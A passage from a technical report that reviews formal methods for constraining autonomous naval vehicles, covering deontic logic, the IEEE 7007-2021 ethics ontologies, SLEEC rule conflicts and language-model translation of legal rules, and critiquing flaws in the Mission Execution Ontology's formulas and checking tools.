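The same test produces no contradiction for the other three codes. O, for example, has no rule against the first robot ending life support, so the robot can do this in an ideal world under O. A follow-up paper, *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2015), reports that Hyper needed 2.596 seconds for the proof. Pellet, an ordinary OWL reasoner, needed 2.548 seconds, so checking a code of this kind does not require special software.

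The result is modest, since anyone can see it in the table. It also depends on the stated assumption that the robots obey, and on a ranking of outcomes that people supplied by hand. The method would be more useful for codes too long for people to check by reading. Bringsjord and colleagues thought that a real code, together with the facts about its setting, might contain up to four million formulas. Such a check could find flaws like the one in Code O, whose single rule is decent but leaves the first robot free to kill, which a reader could easily miss.

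### Duties that arise after a breach

Deontic logic has trouble with rules about what to do once someone has broken another rule. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm pointed this out in 1963, and Furbach and colleagues test a version about theft and punishment. The same pattern can occur in orders for a submarine:

1. The submarine ought to keep clear of ships: □clear
2. It has not kept clear: ¬clear
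3. If it has not kept clear, it ought to send a warning: ¬clear → □warn
4. It ought to be the case that if it keeps clear, it stays silent: □(clear → ¬warn)

Each line is reasonable, but together they lead to a contradiction. Lines 1 and 4 imply that the submarine is clear and silent in every ideal world, so it ought not to send a warning, while lines 2 and 3 imply that it ought to send one.

Hyper found this contradiction in the theft version. It disappears if line 4 becomes "if the submarine keeps clear, it ought to stay silent", or clear → □¬warn, which Furbach and colleagues prefer. Most people would read the two versions of line 4 as the same order, but only the second gives a usable set of rules. This is a drawback for mission planning, because a planner would have to understand the logic well to see why the choice matters.

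A mission graph avoids the problem because it contains no statements about what ought to be. The constraint exit leads to another goal, such as sending a warning. But neither the graph nor standard deontic logic represents who was at fault or what people should do afterwards.

### Norms, violations and responsibility in IEEE 7007-2021

In November 2021, the engineering association IEEE published the standard IEEE 7007-2021, a set of ontologies for "ethically driven" robots and automation systems (IEEE, 2021). Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, who helped to write the standard, describe it in *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (2023) as the first industry standard to offer ontologies of robot ethics. It has a small general ontology, with classes such as agent, plan and situation, and four more specific ontologies.

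| Ontology | Main classes |
|---|---|
| Norms and ethical principles | **Norm:** a rule or law about how agents should or should not act<br>**Ethical theory:** a source of norms<br>**Plan repertoire:** the plans an agent may choose from<br>**Ethical dilemma:** a case where norms conflict or no choice is clearly acceptable |
| Data privacy and protection | **Personal data:** any record about a person<br>**Controller:** whoever administers access to it<br>**Access policy:** the rules for that access |
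| Transparency and accountability | **Explanation:** an answer to a request about what the system did<br>**Audience:** whoever receives it<br>**Transparency concern:** what the audience wants to know |
| Ethical violation management | **Norm violation:** an action that breaks a norm<br>**Ethical behavior monitor:** a person or program that detects it<br>**Responsibility ascription:** the process of assigning responsibility for it |

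Houghtaling and colleagues use the example of a robot that advises a flood rescue team on where to send help and where to take residents. Under two norms, the robot must recommend sending emergency services to an area with a high risk of flooding, and must not recommend evacuating people into an unsafe area. The norms are written as if-then rules on top of OWL. The rule for the second norm applies if an area is unsafe, an evacuation has that area as its destination, and the prohibition covers that evacuation. The reasoner then marks the norm as "activated" and the evacuation as "disabled", so the robot cannot recommend it.

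This rule is easy to follow, but it has the same weakness as a true-or-false constraint, because somebody has to decide beforehand which areas count as unsafe. If every area within reach is unsafe, the rule blocks every evacuation, even one from a flooded street to a school that is only slightly damp.

Houghtaling and colleagues illustrate the ontology of violations with a care robot that fails to give a patient medicine on time. A human operator acts as the monitor and detects the violation. Someone with authority then assigns responsibility and must justify the decision on grounds such as the facts of the case, its causes and the duties of those involved. In the example, a wrongly assembled part caused the fault, so responsibility falls on the company that designed the robot. A legal violation may also lead to a penalty. For the submarine, the ontology's classes could record that it passed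 600 metres from a ship, that a planner had typed 100 instead of 1,000, and that the planner's commander had approved the orders.

Under one of the standard's axioms, an autonomous system acting alone can never be the responsible party. It can share responsibility only for certain violations, and only when humans are also part of the chain. Houghtaling and colleagues argue that such a system has no legal personality, cannot tell right from wrong and would not suffer from any penalty. The naval group and Sparrow would agree that the machine cannot be responsible. However, the axiom does not resolve Sparrow's objection to autonomous weapons, which was that sometimes no human deserves the blame either. If investigators find no grounds against any person, the ontology can record the violation but not a responsible party.

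The standard contains no particular norms, favours no ethical theory and does not explain how to build a compliant robot. It is also hard to use in full with OWL, because its axioms use a more expressive logic. For example, OWL relations connect two things, but the standard's "consents to" connects three, as when a patient consents to share a medical record in a hospital's admission process. Houghtaling and colleagues report that every class and relation has an OWL equivalent but some axioms do not. A robot that runs the OWL version therefore reasons with a weaker set of rules than the published standard contains.

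Houghtaling and colleagues expect validation to improve as people build systems with the standard. The working group is also developing a companion standard, P7007.1, on the risks of artificial intelligence, according to IEEE.

### Exceptions and conflicts between rules

The standard has a class for ethical dilemmas, but a robot also needs a way to determine which rule takes priority when rules conflict. SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal and ethical norms, specify this with a chain of exceptions. As *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* explains, these rules govern how a system responds to particular conditions, not its overall objectives, so they work much like mission constraints.

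*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a care robot whose rule is to open the curtains when the user asks. The first exception is that if the user is undressed, the robot keeps them closed and explains why. The second is that if the user is highly distressed, the robot opens them anyway. When both exceptions apply, the later one prevails, so the order of the clauses gives relieving distress priority over privacy.

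A planner could use the same form for the lifeboat drifting inside a no-go zone:

```
when ZoneBoundaryNear then TurnAway
  unless lifeboatInside then EnterZone
  unless minesInside then TurnAway
```

The submarine now enters the zone to help, unless there are mines. The rule covers a case that a plain constraint misses, but only because the planner thought of lifeboats and mines. Nallur's survey, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), raises this as a general objection to rule-based systems, since designers have to choose the rules in advance.

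Defeasible deontic logic, in which a stronger rule can defeat a weaker one, gets a similar effect without nesting the exceptions. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) describes how each rule has a label and a separate list states which rule beats which. A conclusion stands if some rule supports it and every opposing rule either does not apply or loses to a stronger one. This makes it easier to add exceptions because the planner can leave the old rules as they are.

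Both methods work only for conflicts that somebody has noticed, but software can help find the others. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes one such tool and lists five faults that a set of rules can have. The examples here use the submarine.

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering the rule always breaks another rule | "Surface every hour" and "never rise above 20 m" |
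| Situational conflict | The rule clashes with another in some situations | "Surface when position error is too large" and "stay below 20 m near a lane" |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule changes nothing | "Stay below 15 m near a lane" alongside "stay below 20 m near a lane" |
| Over-restriction | The rules prevent something desirable | A standoff from all vessels that rules out the rendezvous |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow something undesirable | No rule about fishing nets |

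Situational conflicts are easy to miss because each rule looks fine by itself. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a high-risk patient who asks a system to stop monitoring their vital signs, wants privacy, and does not consent to the system calling for help. The system cannot follow both the rule that protects the patient's health and the rule that protects their wishes.

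Deadlines make conflicts between rules harder to spot. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a care robot with two sensible rules. If a smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If it finds the user on the floor, it must call within four minutes, but if the user refuses help, it must not call during those four minutes. If the robot finds the user on the floor at noon, the user refuses help, and the alarm sounds 30 seconds later, the first rule requires a call by 12:02:30 while the second forbids any call before 12:04.

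Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. The robot can then always call in time after an alarm, but it respects the user's refusal for only a minute even when there is no fire. Adding the clause "unless the smoke alarm has sounded" would solve the problem and keep the full ban when there is no alarm. The software can find the clash, but people have to decide how much weight to give a refusal of help.

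They describe two complementary ways to search for such faults. One compares rules in pairs and models their timing closely. The other, which LEGOS-SLEEC uses, examines the whole set at once, because three rules can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. The naval scheme assumes that planners have resolved all conflicts before launch, and tools like these could help them do so.

### Vague terms

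Every method so far needs terms with clear boundaries, but some of the most important rules use vague ones. Under the laws of war, attackers must discriminate between military and civilian targets, and the harm to civilians must be proportionate to the military advantage. Nallur judged in 2020 that no known system could work out whether a response was proportionate.

An engineer can replace "acceptable navigation accuracy" with a figure such as 50 metres, and other engineers can check whether that figure is sensible. "Proportionate" is harder to replace with a number because it compares two things that have no common unit, such as five civilian lives and the destruction of a bridge. A planner could invent a scale for both, but most of the moral judgement would then lie in the choice of scale.

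*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* proposes fuzzy logic for terms such as "highly distressed", so that a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. A user might be distressed to degree 0.7, for example. This fits the way people use such words better than a strict cutoff does. But the robot still has to open the curtains or leave them closed, so somebody has to choose the degree at which it acts. Fuzzy logic is most helpful when several vague conditions combine, because a borderline value for one of them does not have to determine the decision.

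The naval approach leaves the judgement of vague terms to a person. The software tests whether the commander has approved an attack, not whether the attack is proportionate. This condition is either true or false, and it keeps the decision with someone who can answer for it. But the commander judges the situation at the time of approval, so the condition stays true even if a school bus arrives ten minutes later. A second constraint, such as a time limit on the approval, can reduce this risk but not remove it.

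### Translating written rules with language models

Most rules begin as ordinary text, and turning them into logic by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues report that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages of law a day. They tested whether language models could do this work, using part of an Australian code for handling telecommunications complaints. Experts had already written 52 formal rules for that part.

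In one of the better results, a version of GPT-4o with extra training on other parts of the same code produced 45 rules, 36 of which fully matched an expert's rule in both conditions and conclusion. By this measure, one in five of its rules was wrong, and it missed 16 of the experts' 52. The models always labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly in these tests. Their typical mistakes were to include too many or too few conditions, or to join conditions with "and" where the text required "or".

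These figures probably understate the models' performance. The scoring counted some valid extra rules as errors, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones should do better. Human experts also disagree. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders independently formalised the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Even by a generous measure, only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After the coders settled on a common set of terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. This is a strong argument for a shared ontology, whether people or machines do the translation.

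In *PolicyKG*, Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026) used a language model to translate a university's policies into logic and then into SHACL, a standard language for checking whether data meet set requirements. When the system had to choose terms from a fixed vocabulary, it picked exactly the right property name for 11 of 15 data-protection rules, compared with 1 of 15 without the vocabulary.

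PolicyKG also shows that success on one kind of text can transfer poorly to another. On the university's policies, it correctly identified 86.9% of rules as obligations, permissions or prohibitions, and it translated 79.2% of them by its main route through formal logic. When Kaewsawee and colleagues tried it on lease contracts, its average score for recognising rule types fell from 0.81 to 0.37 (1 is perfect), and its score for permissions was only 0.038. Leases often grant a permission with the words "shall be entitled to", and the system treated "shall" as a sign of obligation. Military orders have their own conventions, so a planner could not rely on an error rate measured on university policies or telephone complaints.

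Mistakes in turning rules into code are especially dangerous when a reviewer misses them. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four attempts to use a model from January 2024 to turn legal statements into code. In three of them, the code was wrong but the human reviewer initially accepted it. For a statement about the distance between a satellite and the International Space Station, the code measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude, so it would treat two objects as touching if one were 400 kilometres directly above the other. Four attempts with an old model are too few to estimate current error rates, but a similar mistake could easily affect a submarine, whose shipping-lane rule depends on depth.

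A model might translate the shipping-lane rule with "and" in place of "or". A logical check may not catch such an error, because a wrong rule can still be consistent. A better safeguard is to try the translated rule on a few cases with known answers.

| Distance from lane | Depth | Correct rule ("or") | Mistranslation ("and") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 m | 30 m | Holds | Holds |
| 500 m | 30 m | Holds | Broken |
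| 1,500 m | 5 m | Holds | Broken |
| 500 m | 5 m | Broken | Broken |

An officer who cannot read logic can fill in the third column and compare it with the program's output. Here the mistake makes the submarine too cautious. The opposite mistake, writing "or" instead of "and" in the rule of engagement, would allow an armed vehicle to fire at a confirmed enemy without its commander's approval and with civilians nearby.

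## The classes and rules of the Mission Execution Ontology

A constraint such as "stay 1,000 metres from other vessels" is only one part of a mission. The Mission Execution Ontology (MEO) describes which goal comes first, which constraints cover it, and whether the vehicle has the equipment for both. The ontology is fairly small. Blais and Brutzman (2020), in *Reasoning and querying examples using Protégé tool with transformed AVCL missions*, count 133 axioms in it and another 270 for a single mission about pirates.

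The group's 2018 paper lists the core rules in a table, each as a formula and a plain English sentence. The sentences are a good guide to what the group wants, but several formulas do not match them, and the group could not find a way to write some of the rules in OWL.

### Seven classes

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | A set of orders | SearchAndSample |
| Goal | One task in the mission | Goal1, search Area A |
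| EndCondition | The way a goal ends | Success, failure or constraint |
| Constraint | A condition on a goal or a whole mission | Constraint5, be able to detect vessels within 5,000 m |
| Vehicle | The robot | Sub1 |
| VehicleFeature | A part or ability of the robot | Sonar1 |
| GoalRequirement | Something a goal needs from the vehicle | Detecting a target |

Relations link the classes. A mission includes goals, a constraint applies to a goal or a mission, and a vehicle has features. A feature can fulfill a requirement or test a constraint.

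In the MEO, a constraint is only a name, perhaps with a comment for human readers. Constraint6 stands for the 1,000-metre standoff, but the ontology holds neither the distance nor a way to measure it. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that the model omits the conditions under which a breach is imminent or a goal succeeds or fails. A reasoner could therefore infer that a constraint covers the journey home, but it could not detect that "surface every hour" conflicts with "never rise above 20 m".

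The formula for end conditions lists SUCCEED, FAIL and VIOLATE as individuals. In OWL, the group made them subclasses instead so that it could later add narrower kinds of each. A mission log could then record that a goal ended because of a passing ship, even though the mission graph has a single exit for all constraints.

### Rules for missions and goals

These rules also use ⊓ for "and", =1 for "exactly one", and ≥1 for "at least one". The symbol ∘ joins two relations end to end, so startsWith ∘ isFollowedBy links a mission to everything that comes after its first goal. The symbol ≡ means that two relations always hold together.

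In the 2018 paper, the relation follows(A, B) means that B comes after A, which is easy to misread. The formulas here replace follows with isFollowedBy and isNext with hasNextGoal, the clearer names from version 3.0 of the ontology.

| Rule | Formula | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Mission ⊑ ∃startsWith.Goal ⊓ =1.startsWith | A mission starts with exactly one goal |
| M2 | Mission ⊑ ∃includes.Goal ⊓ ≥1.includes | A mission includes only goals, and at least one |
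| M4 | startsWith ⊑ includes | A mission includes its first goal |
| C3 | appliesTo ∘ includes ⊑ appliesTo | A constraint on a mission applies to all its goals |
| G7 | Goal(G) ⊑ ¬isFollowedBy(G, G) | No goal comes after itself |
| G8 | hasNextGoal ⊑ isFollowedBy | The next goal comes after the current one |
| G9 | isFollowedBy ∘ isFollowedBy ⊑ isFollowedBy | If B comes after A and C after B, then C comes after A |
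| G10 | includes ≡ startsWith ∘ isFollowedBy | All goals in a mission can come after the first |

G7, G8 and G9 together rule out loops of any length. Suppose a failed search of Area A (Goal1) leads to a search of Area B (Goal3), and a failed search of Area B leads back to a search of Area A. By G8, Goal3 comes after Goal1 and Goal1 comes after Goal3. G9 then implies that Goal1 comes after itself, which G7 forbids.

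M1 is weaker in OWL than it looks, because two names in OWL can refer to the same thing. If a planner gives a mission two first goals, GoalX and GoalY, the reasoner infers that they are the same goal. It reports a contradiction only if the ontology implies that they are different.

### Rules for vehicles

A well-formed mission can still be wrong for the vehicle, so two relations describe what the vehicle can do. "Sub1 canExecute Goal1" means that the submarine can complete the goal, and "Sub1 canIdentify Constraint5" means that it can recognise when a breach of the constraint is imminent. The name canExecute comes from the text of the group's papers, but the same idea appears as hasCapability in the 2018 table and as canMeet in version 3.0.

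| Rule | Formula | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| M6 | performableBy(M,V) ⊑ ∀(hasConstraint(M,C) ∘ canIdentify(V,C)) | A vehicle can perform a mission only if it can recognise all the mission's constraints |
| M7 | performableBy(M,V) ⊑ ∀(includes(M,G) ∘ hasCapability(V,G)) | It must also be capable of all the mission's goals |
| V3 | meetsRequirement ≡ hasFeature ∘ canFulfill | A vehicle meets a requirement if and only if one of its features can fulfill it |
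| V4 | hasFeature ∘ canTest ⊑ canIdentify | A vehicle can recognise a constraint if one of its features can test it |
| V5 | hasCapability(V,G) ⊑ ∀(requires(G,R) ⊓ meetsRequirement(V,R)) | A vehicle that meets all of a goal's requirements is capable of that goal |

M6 matters most for ethics because it would rule out a submarine that has orders to avoid other vessels but cannot detect them, even if it could carry out every goal.

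V4 is too permissive, though, because it lets a single feature settle whether the vehicle can recognise a constraint, and many constraints need several. The shipping-lane rule involves both distance and depth. If a planner states that the depth gauge can test it, the reasoner infers that the submarine can recognise a breach, whether or not its navigation works. Goals avoid this problem because V5 lets a goal have several requirements, all of which the vehicle must meet. The group could have split constraints into parts the same way.

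The rules also rely on the planner to describe each feature correctly. A planner could write the triple "Sonar1 canTest Constraint5" even if the sonar detects ships only at 800 metres. The triple would then be false, but nothing in the ontology could reveal this.

### The example mission as triples

Here is the search-and-sample mission for one submarine. The branches match the earlier table for δ. Constraint6 is assumed to cover every goal except the rendezvous. A comma saves repeating the start of a line.

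```
SearchAndSample startsWith Goal1

Goal1 hasNextGoalOnSuccess Goal2
Goal1 hasNextGoalOnFailure Goal3
Goal1 hasNextGoalOnException Goal4

Goal2 hasNextGoalOnSuccess Goal3
Goal2 hasNextGoalOnFailure Goal5
Goal2 hasNextGoalOnException Goal4

Goal3 hasNextGoalOnSuccess Goal4
Goal3 hasNextGoalOnFailure Goal4
Goal3 hasNextGoalOnException Goal4

Goal4 hasNextGoalOnSuccess Goal5
Goal4 hasNextGoalOnFailure Goal5
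Goal4 hasNextGoalOnException Goal5

Constraint1 appliesTo SearchAndSample
Constraint2 appliesTo SearchAndSample
Constraint3 appliesTo Goal1, Goal2, Goal3
Constraint4 appliesTo Goal1, Goal2, Goal3, Goal4
Constraint5 appliesTo SearchAndSample
Constraint6 appliesTo Goal1, Goal2, Goal3, Goal5

Goal1 requires TargetDetection
Goal2 requires SampleCollection
Sub1 hasFeature Sonar1, Sampler1
Sonar1 canFulfill TargetDetection
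Sonar1 canTest Constraint5
Sampler1 canFulfill SampleCollection
```

Goal5 has no branches because the mission ends when Goal5 does. In the 2020 report, Brutzman and colleagues call statements like these "asserted" and those the reasoner adds "inferred".

One inferred fact is that Constraint2, which requires all safety equipment to work, applies to the journey home:

1. Goal4 is the next goal after Goal1 if a constraint ends it, and Goal5 is the next goal after Goal4.
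2. By G8, Goal4 comes after Goal1 and Goal5 comes after Goal4.
3. By G9, Goal5 comes after Goal1.
4. The mission starts with Goal1, so by G10 it includes Goal5.
5. Constraint2 applies to the mission, so by C3 it applies to Goal5.

This is the combination that left the submarine in Area A with a broken beacon. The reasoner lists it among its conclusions without marking it as a problem, so a planner would still have to notice it.

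If the planner notices and wants to waive Constraint2 for the journey home, adding the statement "Constraint2 does not apply to Goal5" produces a contradiction, because a new statement in OWL never cancels an old conclusion. The planner has to delete the mission-wide constraint and attach Constraint2 to Goals 1 to 4 separately. SLEEC rules and defeasible logic, by contrast, let an exception override a general rule.

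The second inferred fact is that Sub1 can identify Constraint5, although nobody wrote a triple that connects the two. It follows by V4, because Sub1 has Sonar1 and Sonar1 can test Constraint5.

### Formulas that do not match their wording

The most common mistake in the 2018 table is to use ∃, "some", where the sentence has "only". M3 is a clear case:

Mission ⊑ ∃hasConstraint.Constraint ⊓ ≥0.hasConstraint

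According to the sentence accompanying the formula, a mission can have zero or more constraints, all of which must belong to the class Constraint. But ∃hasConstraint.Constraint requires at least one constraint. The second half, ≥0, adds no restriction, since the number of constraints is never negative. The formula should use ∀ instead, as in Mission ⊑ ∀hasConstraint.Constraint. A mission with no constraints satisfies this formula because it has no constraint outside the class.

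M2 has the same fault with the opposite effect. Its formula correctly requires a mission to include at least one goal, but it also lets the mission include a vehicle or a no-go zone. The correct version needs both symbols: Mission ⊑ ∀includes.Goal ⊓ ∃includes.Goal. M1 doesn't have this problem because it allows exactly one starting point and requires at least one to be a goal, so the only starting point must be a goal.

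| Rule | What the sentence allows or requires | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| M2 | Only goals, and at least one | At least one goal, with anything else allowed |
| M3 | Any number of constraints, including none | At least one constraint |
| M5 | Any number of suitable vehicles, including none | At least one suitable vehicle |
| G3 | Nothing but a goal can come next | Every goal has a next goal |
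| V5 | Meeting all the requirements gives the capability | Having the capability implies meeting all the requirements |

Of these, G3 causes the most serious problem. If every goal has a next goal and no goal can come after itself, a mission must contain infinitely many goals, so no mission that ends could satisfy the formula.

M6, M7 and V5 have a further problem with their symbols. M6 uses ∘ to join hasConstraint and canIdentify, but these relations do not meet end to end, since the first ends at a constraint and the second begins at a vehicle. The sentence calls for an "if" inside the "for all":

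performableBy(M,V) → ∀C (hasConstraint(M,C) → canIdentify(V,C))

V5 uses "and" in the same place. Taken literally, its formula implies that a vehicle is capable of a goal only if the goal requires everything there is.

G10 is the most interesting mistake, because the formula looks reasonable but contradicts three other rules in the table:

1. By M1, the mission has exactly one first goal, Goal1.
2. By M4, the mission includes Goal1.
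3. By G10, everything the mission includes comes after its first goal, so Goal1 comes after Goal1.
4. G7 forbids this.

Under these four rules, no mission can exist. The error is easy to repair by limiting G10 to goals other than the first. The OWL version avoided the contradiction by luck. OWL lets an author state that a chain of relations implies another relation, but not the reverse, so the group could write only the half of G10 that causes no contradiction, which is that a mission includes any goal that comes after its first goal.

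Because the other half is lost, a planner can state that the mission includes Goal6 without giving any branch that leads to it, and this breaks no rule. The 2018 paper suggests getting around the limit with an extra relation that both sides of G10 imply. This does not work, because two relations can each imply a third without being equivalent.

These mistakes may not have affected the group's own tests, which ran on the OWL files rather than the table, but they would affect anyone who built a checker from the published formulas. They also weaken the group's case that precise logic makes orders easier to trust, since a planner who relied on the English sentences would be relying on rules missing from the formulas.

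### The "for all" in M6, M7 and V5

The example derivation showed that Sub1 can identify one constraint, but it could not show that Sub1 can perform the mission. For that, the reasoner has to establish that the vehicle can identify every constraint the mission has.

Half of M6 is easy to write in OWL, as the 2018 paper points out. With canPerform as the reverse of performableBy, the rule is a simple chain:

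canPerform ∘ hasConstraint ⊑ canIdentify

If a vehicle can perform a mission and the mission has a constraint, then the vehicle can identify that constraint. This rule is logically correct but makes a poor safety check. If a planner writes "Sub1 canPerform SearchAndSample" for a submarine with no sonar, the reasoner reports no error and infers that Sub1 can identify all six constraints, including the one about detecting ships.

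The chain catches the mistake only if the ontology also states that Sub1 cannot identify Constraint5. The group suggests a similar approach, ruling out a vehicle if there is some constraint it cannot recognise. This replaces "all" with "some", which OWL handles well, but somebody has to list what each vehicle cannot do, because under the open-world assumption a missing "can" does not mean "cannot".

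The group also wanted the opposite inference, from a vehicle's abilities to the missions it can perform. OWL has no general rule for this, because a chain starts from individual links, such as one between a constraint and a sonar, and cannot establish that a list is complete.

It is possible to write the rule for one named vehicle at a time:

∀hasConstraint.(∃canIdentify⁻.{Sub1}) ⊑ ∃performableBy.{Sub1}

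The raised minus sign reverses a relation, and the braces pick out a single individual. The rule means that if Sub1 can identify every constraint a mission has, then Sub1 can perform the mission. A full version would add the same test for goals. A fleet of 20 submarines would need 20 such rules, which is tedious but manageable. Planners would also have to declare that the mission has no constraints beyond the six listed, or the reasoner would allow for a seventh that Sub1 cannot identify.

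In 2018 the group left the problem for further study. Version 3.0, which the Naval Postgraduate School publishes as an OWL file, still has no axiom for M6, M7 or V5. It contains an empty relation called canPerformAllGoals, marked "TODO". The file's written description of when a vehicle can perform a mission covers the goals but omits the part of M6 about recognising constraints.

This gap makes some of the group's claims too strong. In the 2022 paper, Brutzman and colleagues write that the MEO can validate that vehicles can complete a mission's goals and that they comply with its constraints in every possible execution. Without M7 and V5, the reasoner cannot infer from a vehicle's features that it can complete a goal. The claim about compliance would be too strong even with every rule in place, because the rules cover what a vehicle can recognise, not what it then does.

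### The ban on loops

The other rule that the group could not write is G7, which bans a goal from coming after itself. OWL can express such a ban by declaring the relation irreflexive, but G9 makes isFollowedBy transitive, so if A is followed by B and B by C, A is also followed by C. OWL does not allow a relation to be both transitive and irreflexive, because it limits how relations can be defined to keep its reasoning decidable. A comment in version 3.0 notes that reasoners will not handle the combination. The 2018 paper instead attributes the difficulty to G7 being about a specific goal and not goals in general.

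Version 3.0 therefore divides the work between two relations. isFollowedBy is transitive, and hasNextGoal is irreflexive. The file calls this "a weak form of Rule G7", because it catches only the shortest loops:

| Branches | Does version 3.0 report a contradiction? |
|---|---|
| Goal1 leads to Goal1 | Yes |
| Goal1 leads to Goal3, which leads to Goal1 | No |

The weak form is still useful. In the pirate mission, Blais and Brutzman found two goals that led directly back to themselves, which no earlier check had detected.

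For longer loops, the group uses a query that searches a mission for goals that follow themselves. The query is listed on the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* project page. It needs an active reasoner, because the file contains only direct links and the reasoner has to infer the rest. In the second row of the table, the reasoner would infer that Goal1 comes after itself, and the query would then find Goal1. This is a good solution, and it restores everything that the weak form of G7 lost. However, a loop appears as a search result and not as a contradiction, so a planner who runs only the reasoner will miss it.

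The group has since allowed loops that have time-outs, but version 3.0 of the ontology still describes the graph of goals as having no loops. It also rejects the simplest useful loop, in which a failed search leads to another attempt at the same goal, but accepts a loop that returns to the first goal through a second one.

### Changes up to version 3.0

Most of the changes since 2018 are new names.

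| 2018 table | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| GoalRequirement | IntendedOutcome |
| requires | mustSatisfy |
| meetsRequirement | canAchieve |
| hasCapability | canMeet |
| canTest | canMeasure |
| appliesTo | constrains |
| SUCCEED, FAIL, VIOLATE | SUCCESS, FAILURE, EXCEPTION |

Some changes in version 3.0 fix faults. M2, M3 and M5 now use ∀ for "only", so a mission may have no constraints or vehicles. Version 3.0 also declares that nothing can belong to two of the seven main classes, which helps to expose planners' mistakes. Suppose a planner writes "SearchAndSample includes Sub1", where Sub1 is a vehicle. Because a mission includes only goals, an OWL reasoner infers that Sub1 is a goal. Nothing can be both a vehicle and a goal, so the reasoner reports a contradiction and the planner learns of the mistake.

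Under a new rule, if a constraint applies to a goal, the mission that includes the goal has that constraint. M6 would need this rule to take account of constraints that apply only to individual goals. Version 3.0 keeps the relation "the mission has this constraint" separate from "this constraint applies to the mission". If it treated one as the reverse of the other, C3 would pass the constraint on to every other goal. Constraint3, which requires all mission systems to work during Goals 1 to 3, would then also apply to the journey home.

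Other changes bring new problems. One axiom requires every goal to have a next goal for at least one of the three outcomes. A final goal has no next goal, so the reasoner infers that an unnamed one exists, which repeats the mistake in G3. The axiom is also too weak to help with forgotten branches, because a goal with only a success branch satisfies it.

The change from canTest to canMeasure broke V4. In version 3.0, anything that a feature can measure is an EndCondition, and anything that a vehicle can identify is a Constraint. V4 still infers that a vehicle can identify whatever its features can measure. If Sub1's sonar can measure Constraint5, then Constraint5 is both an EndCondition and a Constraint, which the new separation of classes forbids. The reasoner would report a contradiction for any vehicle with a feature that can measure anything. Making canMeasure point to constraints would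 fix this.

The group may not have noticed because its mission files contained nothing that V4 applies to. The Naval Postgraduate School's file for the Sailor Overboard mission contains eight goals and their branches but no vehicles or constraints. The file also uses the relation hasNextOnSuccess, whereas version 3.0 defines hasNextGoalOnSuccess. A reasoner would treat these as unrelated, so with version 3.0 it would not connect the goals to one another and would infer only that the mission includes Goal1. The group may have fixed this since, as a build log from the Naval Postgraduate School shows the group switching to a conversion program named for version 3.0.

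Drafts of version 3.1 from the Naval Postgraduate School include narrower kinds of constraint, such as GeospatialConstraint, and draw on a study that collected 565 "risk elements" for handing decisions to autonomous systems. Each risk element is a question, such as whether everyone accountable for a system has had training in the law of armed conflict. The ontology stores each question as a class, with its text in a comment. A commander could use the questions as a checklist, but a reasoner cannot interpret the comments, so it cannot check a mission against them.

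## Checking mission orders by logic before they run

The rules of the Mission Execution Ontology have no effect until a program applies them to a particular mission. The naval group publishes its programs for doing this and logs of their output, so anyone can see how they check a mission. The group's simplest test mission is Sailor Overboard, in which a robot aircraft or boat finds a sailor who has fallen from a ship, keeps watch until rescuers arrive and then returns.

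In the 2020 report, Brutzman and colleagues want orders to be correct in syntax, with no typing errors or gaps, and in meaning, with no contradictions or missing prerequisites. The published tools check syntax and find contradictions reasonably well, but they are much weaker at finding what a planner has left out.

### From an AVCL file to triples

| Step | Program | Result for Sailor Overboard |
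|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | XML validator | No errors |
| Conversion to triples | A stylesheet, which is a set of rules for rewriting XML | Eight goals, of which Goals 6, 7 and 8 are final |
| Reasoning | HermiT, inside the ontology editor Protégé | New facts about the mission |
| Queries | ARQ, a query program | Tables of goals and branches |

A build log from the Naval Postgraduate School shows validation, conversion and queries running as one batch for six missions. These queries run without a reasoner, which a person starts separately in Protégé.

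The stylesheet breaks each goal into short statements. Goal 2, in which the robot heads for the sailor's best known position, becomes:

```
Goal2 isA Goal
Goal2 hasNextOnSuccess Goal4
Goal2 hasNextOnFailure Goal3
Goal2 hasNextOnException Goal5
Goal2 isPartOfPhase "Locate"
```

Other stylesheets turn the same AVCL file into Lisp and Prolog programs, which helps keep the versions consistent. Brutzman's *corrected mission sequence, see diagnostic analysis in teams chat* (2022), a change to Sailor Overboard, updated the AVCL, Lisp, Prolog and triple files together.

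The reasoner cannot use some of a mission's content. One query in the build log lists 23 relations that link the ontology's classes, and none describes a goal's location, depth or duration. This ontology cannot detect a search area inside a no-go zone, even when the AVCL file gives the area's coordinates, although an ontology could in principle do so.

The conversion can also change what the orders mean. According to AVCL's documentation, a mission is complete when a goal fails and has no failure branch. The stylesheet instead sends the robot to the goal it would have pursued after a success, and prints a warning. The log contains 39 of these substitutions across the six missions. Many are sensible. For example, a robot tracking a lifeboat should not stop because one radio report failed.

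The substitution is much less sensible in *HospitalShipEmDecoy3.Defender.EthicalControlOODA.xml* (Brutzman, 2020), a mission for a swarm of armed drones. Its goals include "Threat Signals Received", "Move to Threat" and an attack, none of which has a failure branch. After conversion, drones that receive no threat signal move to the threat anyway, and drones that cannot reach it go on to the attack. The Lisp and Prolog versions contain the same substitutes. A safer converter would not produce a mission until the planner had filled in the missing branches.

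### The three mission queries

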